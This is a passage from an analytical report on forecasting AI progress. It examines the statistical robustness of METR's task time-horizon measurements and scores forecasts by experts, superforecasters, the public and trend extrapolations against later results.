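where b is the slope of the curve. The b² term is a form of regularization, a penalty that keeps a statistical fit from taking extreme values. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most of the data lie on tasks shorter than its horizon, where its success rate is high. A shallower line drawn through those points takes longer to come down to 50%, so the penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models. For weak models it tended to lower them. Removing it cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%, and took Opus 4.6 from about 14 hours 30 minutes to 11 hours 59 minutes.

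Another problem is that the logistic curve assumes a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and those few failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. To see how much this mattered, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its headline 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

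METR also checked whether models did better on the roughly 15% of tasks that are public and so might have been in training data. Dropping these tasks changes the 50% horizon by 5 to 10% for most models, but it cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few RE-Bench problems account for almost all of that drop. One involves training a small chat model, at which Opus 4.6 always succeeded and Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Opus 4.6 is also strong on other optimization problems, so METR suspects that the model has a real skill that happens to help a lot on a few tasks.

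The task lengths are also uncertain. METR compared repeated attempts by different people and found that 80% of individual times fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where an expert had estimated the length, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors are a particular problem for the longest tasks, because a task is more likely to be placed in that group if someone overestimated its length. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than their labels.

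METR tried two ways to estimate the effect of noise in the task lengths. The first was to cap every length at eight hours. The second, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds extra noise to the lengths, records how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon without noise. The SIMEX result suggests that the leading models' horizons would be about 30% lower without the noise, but the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%.

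The next table shows roughly how these choices affect Opus 4.6. The shifts are in doublings, relative to the corrected figure.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected figure, March 2026 | 12 h | 0 |
| With the regularization mistake | 14.5 h | +0.3 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 h | −0.2 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passes | 9 h | −0.4 |
| Noise in task lengths removed by SIMEX | about 8.5 h | −0.5 |
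| Alternative curve with the largest reduction | about 8 h | −0.6 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 h | −0.7 |

All of these figures fall well inside the published interval, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any of them. But all the shifts except the one from the old mistake are downward. They overlap, so adding them together would be wrong, but a single estimate for Opus 4.6 on TH1.1 should probably be below 12 hours. By contrast, reasonable alternative curves raise the 80% horizon, by as much as 100% for some recent models.

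### When the target moves after the forecast

A forecast's measured error can change after the fact because METR has revised its estimates for models that had not changed. A summer 2025 forecast that GPT-5 would have a 50% horizon of 138 minutes would have matched METR's first measurement exactly. In January 2026, TH1.1 raised the estimate to 214 minutes, which would have made the same forecast 0.6 doublings too low. A forecast of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 would have been 0.3 doublings too low by the February 2026 estimate and exactly right by the March one.

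Revisions affect forecasts that extend a trend more, because they change both the starting point and the slope. A forecaster who starts from Opus 4.5 and projects one year ahead gets 22 hours with the TH1 values (289 minutes and a 165-day doubling time) and 37 hours with the TH1.1 values (320 minutes and a 131-day doubling time). The two results differ by 0.7 doublings, even though the model and method are the same.

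No single factor converts horizons on TH1 to horizons on TH1.1. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites. Costa found that a model one doubling ahead of another on TH1 was 1.2 doublings ahead on TH1.1, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. If a single factor worked, the gap would be one doubling on both suites. The wider gaps on TH1.1 fit with METR's finding that the horizons of older models got shorter and those of newer models got longer, and they account for most of the drop in the doubling time from 165 days to 131.

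Seven models is a very small sample. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models measured on both suites, assuming the same noise and spread. There is therefore no well-tested way to convert a forecast made with TH1.1 in mind for comparison with TH2.

METR's confidence intervals are not very reassuring either. The TH1.1 doubling time falls within the TH1 interval, but METR points out that this interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. Even replacing only part of the suite shortened the doubling time by a fifth.

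### Reanalyses from outside METR

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and let the data determine the relationship. In the simpler of their two models, the log-odds that AI system j succeeds on a task of length t are

log-odds = aⱼ − b f(log₂ t).

Here aⱼ is the system's ability, and all systems share the slope b and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function can be curved, but it never decreases as tasks get longer. METR in effect assumes that f is a straight line. The more elaborate model also gives each task its own difficulty, which is the value expected for its length with adjustments for its family and for the task itself.

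They tested both models by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both did better than the straight line on all 12 accuracy measures, largely because of the flat stretch in f between 2 and 30 minutes. For AI systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, some to values outside METR's 95% intervals, so the rise from GPT-4 to the 2024 models is the least trustworthy part of the chart.

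They also found that repeated attempts at a task are far less informative than METR's model implies. If attempts were independent, about 60% of AI-task pairs should show the same result on every attempt, but 83% did. An AI that fails a task once will usually keep failing it, so running it six or eight times on one task provides much less information than testing it on six or eight different tasks.

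Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they rescaled the abilities from their more elaborate model and plotted them against release dates, the points nearly coincided with METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on the suite even where its labels in minutes are off. It is unknown whether this will hold for longer tasks. The straight line works well from 30 minutes to 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends, but f could in principle flatten again beyond that, in the range TH2 was built to reach.

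The exponential trend doesn't depend on the logistic curve either. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* points out that many other curves fit the successes and failures reasonably well and give the same trend.

The trend is a much less certain guide to the future. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then fits a line through the horizons. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* combines these steps in a single Bayesian model and tries four shapes for the growth of ability over time. The four shapes agree about the past and predict held-out results about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. METR's own comparison ruled out only a straight line and a hyperbola. Gentler acceleration or slowing remains possible, and it would take years of data to tell which is happening. The post's title also describes METR's 80% horizons as "an order of magnitude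 off", a far larger error than the factor of two METR found by changing the curve.

### Two objections to the measure itself

Nathan Witkin and Gary Marcus have both argued, for different reasons, that METR is measuring the wrong thing, and fixing the statistics cannot address that objection.

Witkin's complaint about the small sample of baseliners can be checked against METR's own figures for noise. If single attempts mostly fall within a factor of three of the true task length, the average of four successful attempts will mostly fall within a factor of about 1.6. That error is tolerable for one task, and the errors partly cancel across a suite of over 200 tasks. Averaging does not remove bias, however, and no one has tested whether stronger baseliners took the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

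METR concedes Witkin's other point, that the tasks are unrealistic, but not his conclusion that they tell us almost nothing about the future of knowledge work. It has some evidence that the trend is informative about other work, having found similar exponential trends in several domains outside software, though at very different levels. Records from real work also suggest a similar trend at a different level. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026, but it was still below 50% when the best public horizon was on the order of a day. Witkin is right that nobody should apply a level from METR's chart to office work, but he goes too far in concluding that the tasks tell us almost nothing about it.

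In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus raises a more basic objection to expressing a task's difficulty as the time a human expert needs. He finds the tasks diverse and carefully built, and he mostly praises the technical report. One task, writing code that matches payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. People are slow at it because the specification is 3,000 words long and has many edge cases, but there's no obvious reason why these should make it hard for an AI. Conversely, a person can circle the r's in "strawberry" in a moment, but language models were notorious for getting such tasks wrong.

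How well human time predicts difficulty for AI depends on the kind of work. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian find that it predicts AI success well overall, but badly for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. They also cite two cases where it predicts poorly. When METR tried to extend the method to questions about videos, human time and AI success had little to do with each other, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues found weak prediction across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Strong models also occasionally fail on trivial tasks, which distorts METR's curves and is what Marcus would expect. His premise that human time doesn't predict difficulty for AI holds for much of the economy, but not for the software tasks on which METR built its chart, and the horizon is meant to describe only those tasks.

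Marcus also complains that METR's blog and tweets dropped the qualifications in its technical report. METR has since published a note on limitations, a list of answers to common misreadings, and the warning about values above 16 hours. Most of these came in 2026, after the chart had become famous.

### Slope or level

The slope of the trend is more reliable than the level. The level depends on which tasks METR included, who its baseliners were, what shape of curve it fitted, and whether an expert correctly guessed the length of a twenty-hour task. Any of these can shift a leading model's horizon by half a doubling or more, but most shift neighbouring models together and so barely change the slope. The slope is more sensitive to the choice of task suite, and even more so to the choice of starting year. A change of suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

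Uncertainty about the slope matters more the further ahead a forecast looks, because its effect grows with time, while uncertainty about the level stays at around one doubling in each direction. Two forecasts that start from the same level but assume doubling times of 131 and 165 days differ by only 0.6 doublings after a year, well within the noise of a single measurement, and take about 21 months to differ by a full doubling. A miss of less than one doubling on a one-year forecast is therefore very weak evidence about whether the forecaster had the right idea of the pace.

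## Surveys and forecasting panels of experts, superforecasters and the public

LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, asked for forecasts in the unit METR uses, so the answers can be compared directly with METR's chart. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, which is the number who completed both this wave and the first. The panel's make-up varies little between waves. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. More than half of LEAP's experts are therefore economists or policy researchers.

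The experts answered with care, spending a median of 44 minutes on each survey in the first three waves and writing reasons for their forecasts (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Most of the superforecasters qualified by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

### The 80% horizon at the end of 2026

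One question was about the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The stated baseline was 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

From 20 April to the end of the year is 8.4 months, which gives the pace behind each forecast:

doubling time = 8.4 months / log₂(forecast / 1.5 hours).

The experts' median forecast amounts to 1.18 doublings, which implies a doubling time of 7.1 months. The superforecasters' forecast implies 6.9 months and the public's 8.4. The expert and superforecaster figures are close to METR's old estimate of seven months. Three months before the survey opened, METR had published a doubling time of 131 days, at which the time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 5.8 hours by the end of the year. With a doubling time of four months, it would reach 6.4 hours, which is 0.9 doublings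 above the expert median.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute described this as already within the range of the expert and superforecaster medians, though it was 0.13 doublings below the experts' forecast and 0.18 below the superforecasters'. It exceeded only the public's forecast. However, the forecasts were for the end of December, and the result came 18 days after the survey opened.

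Kinniment and colleagues reported a 50% horizon of 27 hours in November. Dividing it by four or five, the usual ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, gives an 80% horizon of 5.4 to 6.8 hours, which would make the experts' forecast 0.7 to 1.0 doublings too low. Dividing by eleven, the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5, gives 2.5 hours, which would make the forecast slightly too high. The panel was also forecasting results on a different suite, since TH1.1 was current when it answered. The forecast was most likely too low by a little under one doubling, which is about the size of METR's error bars.

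### How much of the miss is publication delay

The panelists' baseline of 1.5 hours was the record among published measurements, but the best model in existence was probably at about twice that. A model that METR had finished measuring by 8 May must have been finished or nearly finished on 20 April, because METR's runs and repairs take at least one to two weeks and training a model takes far longer than the few days left over. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) dates the crossing of three hours to April.

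The higher figure of 3.1 hours is 1.05 doublings above the experts' baseline of 1.5 hours. If they had known of it and expected the same growth, they would have forecast 3.1 × 2.27, or 7.0 hours. If the 80% horizon ends the year at about 6 hours, that forecast would be 0.2 doublings too high, while their actual forecast would be 0.8 doublings too low. On those numbers, the old baseline rather than the assumed growth rate accounts for the whole miss.

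This depends heavily on the horizon at the end of the year. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months from the Mythos result, it would have reached about 13 hours by the end of December. The experts' forecast would then have been two doublings too low, one because of the baseline they started from and one because of the pace they assumed. Applying the usual ratios to METR's November figure suggests a horizon well below 13 hours, though that figure covers only public models, and TH2's tasks may be harder for their length than TH1.1's.

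Publication delay only partly excuses a forecast that was too low. The question was about a date eight months away, and a forecaster who knows that METR publishes weeks or months behind the laboratories can allow for the delay. But a low forecast may not mean the expert misjudged the pace of progress, because an out-of-date starting point can be enough to make it a doubling too low.

### Eight hours at 80%

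The panel also forecast when a model would reach 80% success on software tasks of eight hours or more. The median forecast was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

These dates don't fit well with the forecasts for the end of 2026. The table shows the doubling times implied by each group's two answers, first up to the end of 2026 and then from there to the eight-hour mark. The ranges in the last column allow for reaching that mark at the beginning or the end of the forecast year.

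| Group | 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Doubling time to end of 2026 | Year of 8 hours at 80% | Doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 h | 7.1 months | 2030 | 29 to 39 months |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 h | 6.9 months | 2028 | 10 to 20 months |
| Public | 3 h | 8.4 months | 2037 | 7 to 8 years |

Together, the experts' medians imply that the trend holds until December and then slows to a quarter of its speed or less. Uncertainty about the pace alone would not produce this slowdown, because someone who expects steady growth at an uncertain rate should still get their median date from their median estimate of that rate.

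Some of the panel may have expected a slowdown. In the first wave, experts gave an average 28% chance that AI would stay close to its 2025 abilities until 2030. The wording may also have mattered, because 80% success on tasks of "8 hours or more", read literally, includes tasks of 20 or 30 hours and so is harder to achieve than an 80% horizon of eight hours. People may also think about growth when estimating hours, and about how impressive the achievement sounds when estimating years.

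These forecasts can't be scored until AI reaches an 80% horizon of eight hours, but that looks close. A horizon of 5.4 to 6.8 hours is between a quarter and a little over half of a doubling short. Even from the low estimate of 2.5 hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach eight hours by the end of 2027. If the trend continues, the expert median will be about three years too late and the superforecasters' median no more than one or two.

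### Scores on other benchmarks

LEAP's panelists have been less accurate in forecasting mathematics than time horizons. FrontierMath is a set of original research-level problems that can each take a mathematician hours or days. In 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on it by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Murphy and colleagues report that 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by then. Todd, a panelist who says his own early forecasts were also too low, gives the actual scores as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

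The test changed in between. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Correcting a faulty problem can raise the score of an unchanged model, so part of the jump to 94% may come from the update. The update is unlikely to explain the whole jump, and the experts' figure for 2030 would have been too low even with a generous allowance for it.

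The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

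The error is less serious than it sounds. A reader of the post pointed out that the set had 15 problems, so 33% means five solved. When the panel answered, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecast was still much too low, but on a test this small, one problem changes the score by nearly seven percentage points.

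The volunteers in AI Digest's 2025 survey did much better on the same kind of question. AI Digest recruited the 421 volunteers, mostly early in their careers, largely through X and its newsletter. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the volunteers' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The figures in brackets are the scores after OpenAI announced its o3 model, around the time the survey opened.

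| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. Many forecasters expected high scores on SWE-bench Verified because developers were competing hard for the top score and because benchmark scores approach the maximum quickly once they pass the halfway point. Both arguments are sensible, and Epoch AI found it slightly puzzling that scores hadn't got closer to 90%. On Cybench, some respondents expected low published scores because companies would avoid advertising a dangerous ability. Others thought the benchmark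 looked hard and didn't extend the existing trend.

The match between the forecast and the RE-Bench result is weaker than it looks, because the result covers only one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI thinks other models of the time might have scored higher.

A larger and older test comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks worked for four months on questions about AI, climate, nuclear war and disease. They wrote out their arguments in teams and could win prizes for accuracy and for persuading others. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what then happened in AI:

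| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Faster progress in language models makes all four events more likely, so the table is better read as showing one large error about the pace of that progress than four separate errors. Multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities gives a 1 in 30,000 chance of all four happening, but that calculation wrongly treats the events as independent.

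The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected far more from green hydrogen and from machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air than either delivered. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon removal in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. These forecasts were too high by five to six doublings, a larger error than any this kind of survey has produced for AI.

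### Work, revenue and danger

Forecasts of AI's effects have been both too high and too low. LEAP asked what share of US working hours would involve help from generative AI, as estimated by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis or a similar study. The median expert forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, as quoted on the forecasting page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*. Todd puts the 2025 result at 5.7%, about 1.4 times the forecast.

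But LEAP gave the panelists a baseline that was later revised upward. It showed them 2% for November 2024, from an early version of the study, while a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Starting from 2%, the experts expected the share to double in about a year, but it grew by only about 40% from the revised midpoint. If they had seen 4.1% and still expected it to double, they would have forecast 8.2%, about 1.4 times the actual share.

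Something similar happened with revenue in the AI Digest survey. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion, an error of 0.9 doublings. The survey gave forecasters a baseline of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December 2024 the total was about $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' expected growth, a factor of 3.4, to the newer figure gives nearly $22 billion. The old baseline thus explains about half of the error, and the rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold in a year. Superforecasters have since underestimated revenue again. Todd reports that they expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026, and that the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

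The same volunteers overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. Measured in doublings, this was their largest error, at −1.7, though Epoch AI suspects that many volunteers just picked a small round number.

They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise the official risk ratings of its models. They gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, 65% for the same change in autonomy, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such forecasts as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and answering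 50% to everything scores 0.25. These three forecasts score 0.26, mostly because of the 30% forecast. On that question, many respondents had focused on whether AI could invent a new kind of threat and had given too little thought to how it could help a beginner.

Forecasters have so far been roughly right about AI's effect on the economy as a whole. Todd says that he and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one.

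### Forecasts by AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times. Respondents estimate when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (high-level machine intelligence) and when the same will be true of every occupation (full automation of labour). The table takes the numbers of respondents from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and the dates from Grace and colleagues, except for the latest survey's dates, which come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

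| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of machines better at every task | 50% chance of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest survey in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. About 10% of the researchers it contacted replied. AI Impacts thinks staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it uses to find researchers.

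None of these dates can be scored yet, but some of the smaller predictions can. In 2016 the researchers estimated when 32 narrower tasks would become feasible, such as transcribing speech or beating people at particular games. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that their answers implied about nine of the tasks would be feasible by early 2023, and counted ten that were. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which got worse when Levermore multiplied or divided all the predicted waits by 1.5. The predicted dates were too late for text and coding and too early for games and robotics, and the errors roughly cancelled.

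This is the best result for experts in any of the surveys, but Levermore himself decided which tasks counted as done, and he said the true number could be anywhere from 7 to 15. He did the scoring in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. The total also came out right because robotics tasks were achieved earlier than forecast and programming tasks later, so it is little help in judging forecasts about software.

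The researchers expected progress in mathematics to be much slower than it was. Todd reports that the median researcher in the December 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes for these seven problems since 2000. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. LEAP's experts were closer. In 2025, their median probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 was 60%, though a quarter of them put it below 30% and a quarter above 81%.

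The 2023 survey included predictions about tasks closer to those METR measures. Researchers gave at least an even chance that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and to fine-tune a language model on its own. Fine-tuning GPT-2 is one of the RE-Bench problems, and by the end of 2025 the best model's average across five of those problems was above the human reference score. AI therefore seems to have reached the fine-tuning milestone two or three years before the researchers' date.

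Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecast date for machines that are better than humans at every task moved 13 years closer. Their dates for 32 individual tasks moved by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later, so the researchers seem unlikely to have derived the first date from the others. Grace and colleagues also asked them how much of the way to human level their own field had come since they joined it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about tasks and 93 for the one about occupations. The researchers gave such different answers to nearly the same question that they probably don't have a settled long-run forecast.

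### Experts, superforecasters and the public compared

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The 2022 tournament supports his comparison of experts and superforecasters. Experts gave the actual AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

Across all 38 resolved questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The experts had expected more progress in both AI and climate technology, which made their AI forecasts more accurate but their climate technology forecasts less so. Their success on AI may therefore reflect a general expectation of fast technological progress rather than special insight into the field. There were also very few AI specialists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, counts between five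 and nine on each of the tournament's long-range AI questions.

Superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did in 2022, but by 2026 they expected it earlier. In the 2022 survey, the median date for an "advanced AI" that passes a two-hour Turing test and three other tests was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. In LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters put artificial general intelligence at 2047 and experts at 2050, assuming it arrives this century. LEAP defines it as a system that outperforms the top tenth of professionals at nearly all desk work for no more than five times the cost. Because the definitions differ, only the order of the two groups can be compared across the surveys, not the years. Superforecasters also gave the earlier date for an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success. They seem to have moved further than the experts since 2022, and their forecast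 is the better one on the only time-horizon question that is close to being settled.

Members of the public expect less progress than either experts or superforecasters on most questions. The gap depends on how far ahead they are forecasting. For the end of 2026, the public's median was 0.2 doublings below the experts', with all respondents shown the same baseline. For the date when AI reaches an eight-hour time horizon at 80% reliability, the public's median was seven years later than the experts'. Murphy and colleagues checked whether inattentive respondents were responsible for the gap. They compared members of the public who had forecast well in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and found no consistent difference in how much progress the two groups expected.

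An expert's field also seems to matter little. In LEAP's first three waves, computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers gave similar answers, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. Individuals do differ a great deal. About half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty.

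Working at a leading AI company may matter more. Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in August 2026, and 91% expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. In a survey of nearly 11,000 US adults the same month, 39% expected this. The staff may know more, or people who expect such advances may be more likely to join Anthropic. The AI Digest volunteers were also unusually confident in AI and forecast benchmark results well, but those among them with the shortest timelines were no more accurate than the rest.

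In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so it gives little guidance about the long term.

### Why the forecasts came out low

Todd blames his early misses partly on reverting to an older trend. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often put his forecast halfway between the two rates. The LEAP medians fit this explanation well, since both experts and superforecasters were within weeks of METR's old seven-month figure. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. But someone using such a formula has to choose where the trend begins, and for time horizons that choice changes the doubling time from nearly seven months to under four.

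A simpler possibility is that panelists doubled the current number, whatever it measured and whether the deadline was eight months or a year away. The public's answer of 3 hours is exactly twice the baseline of 1.5 hours. The experts' forecast of 4% of working hours is twice the 2% that LEAP showed them, and their 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro is about twice the one problem in 15 that the best models had solved. Three questions are too few to establish this, but it would explain why the same people's forecasts were too low on fast-moving benchmarks and about right on the slower spread of AI at work.

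Todd's other explanation is that forecasters think about scores linearly. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, because the odds of solving a problem roughly double in both cases. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts show this mistake. The experts expected the score to rise from one problem in 15 to 14% in the first year, a gain of 7 points, and then by 19 more points over four years, or about 5 a year. That is nearly steady progress in points, but the odds of solving a problem would grow by a factor of 2.3 in the first year and only 1.3 in each year after it, which is a sharp slowdown.

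This can't explain the FrontierMath result. During 2025 the best score rose from 24% to 40.7%, which multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 2.2. Extending that growth in the odds for nine months, rather than extrapolating the score linearly, would have given a forecast of 55% for September 2026. The actual score was 94%. Either progress in mathematics sped up, or the June corrections made a large difference, or both.

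Question wording strongly affects forecasts of long-range dates, but its effect on forecasts for near-term tasks is weaker and less regular. In the 2016 survey, researchers asked when there would be a 50% chance of machines being better than humans at every task gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the probability within 40 years gave a median of 30%. Levermore compared the two wordings on ten narrower tasks and found that asking for a probability produced later forecasts on five, the same on three and earlier ones on two. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) estimate that wording shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. They add that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree widely, so better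 wording would reduce the spread of forecasts but not eliminate it.

Out-of-date starting points have caused more error on the short-range questions. They affected forecasts of the time horizon, working hours, revenue and even SWE-bench Verified, where some of AI Digest's respondents reasoned from 55% although o3 had already reached 71.7%. In each case forecasters started from a number below the true one, as happens when something grows quickly and takes months to measure. With a four-month doubling time, a two-month-old baseline is already half a doubling behind.

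## Forecasts that extended the measured trend

The obvious way to forecast from METR's chart is to continue the line. This takes a starting horizon and a doubling time, and the rest is arithmetic:

future horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months ahead / doubling time).

Forecasters who extended the measured trend knew the data well, and many of them worked at METR. They had to decide which doubling time to use. It was about seven months when measured from 2019 but looked more like four when measured from 2024, and in early 2025 only a handful of AI models supported the faster figure.

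### METR's forecast of a month-long task

Kwa and colleagues estimated when AI would reach a 50% horizon of one month, or 167 working hours. They chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who have a month for a task would also outperform them at founding startups and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to become useful, so an AI with that horizon might pick up the background knowledge that METR's tasks leave out. The forecast covers only software tasks.

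The central estimate for reaching a 167-hour time horizon was mid-2029, and a short calculation gives the same date. The best horizon in March 2025 was about one hour, so reaching 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings. At seven months each, those doublings take 52 months.

Kwa and colleagues also gave an 80% interval about two years wide, starting in mid-2028. To get it, they varied their data 10,000 times, for example by resampling the tasks and models and adding random errors to the human times. They say most of their uncertainty comes from possible changes in the trend and from doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, but the interval includes neither.

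Extending the 2024–2025 trend instead moved the date to 2027 or even late 2026. The researchers had little confidence in this forecast because it used only seven models, but there was already some evidence for it. OpenAI's o3, which they added in a later version of the paper, was so far above the long-run trend line that chance alone would produce such a gap only about six times in a thousand.

### The score after 20 months

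A seven-month doubling time, starting from one hour in March 2025, gives 7.2 hours in November 2026, and a four-month doubling time gives 32 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours. The seven-month forecast was 1.9 doublings below that figure, and the four-month forecast was 0.2 doublings above it.

The starting value was measured on TH1 and the result on TH2, so the change of suite could explain part of the error. But for the slow trend to have been right, horizons would have to be nearly four times longer on TH2 than on TH1. The low growth between Claude Opus 4.6's horizon on TH1.1 and the best horizon on TH2 suggests that, if anything, horizons are shorter on TH2.

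An earlier check avoids the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours on TH1 in November 2025, eight months after the forecast. The slow trend gives 2.2 hours for that date and the fast trend gives 4 hours, so the measured horizon was already more than twice the slow trend's value.

Someone who expected a number of doublings halfway between the two trends would also have missed, forecasting 15 hours for November 2026, which is 0.8 doublings too low.

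### When a one-month horizon would now arrive

A one-month horizon is 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues report, reaching it would take nine and a half months, until about September 2027. This is almost two years before METR's central estimate and well before the start of its 80% interval.

The new date assumes that the pace holds and that the 27-hour horizon is correct. The horizon is the less certain assumption over so short a period. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of his reanalysis, which would shift the date by about a month. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the date anywhere from April 2027 to January 2028.

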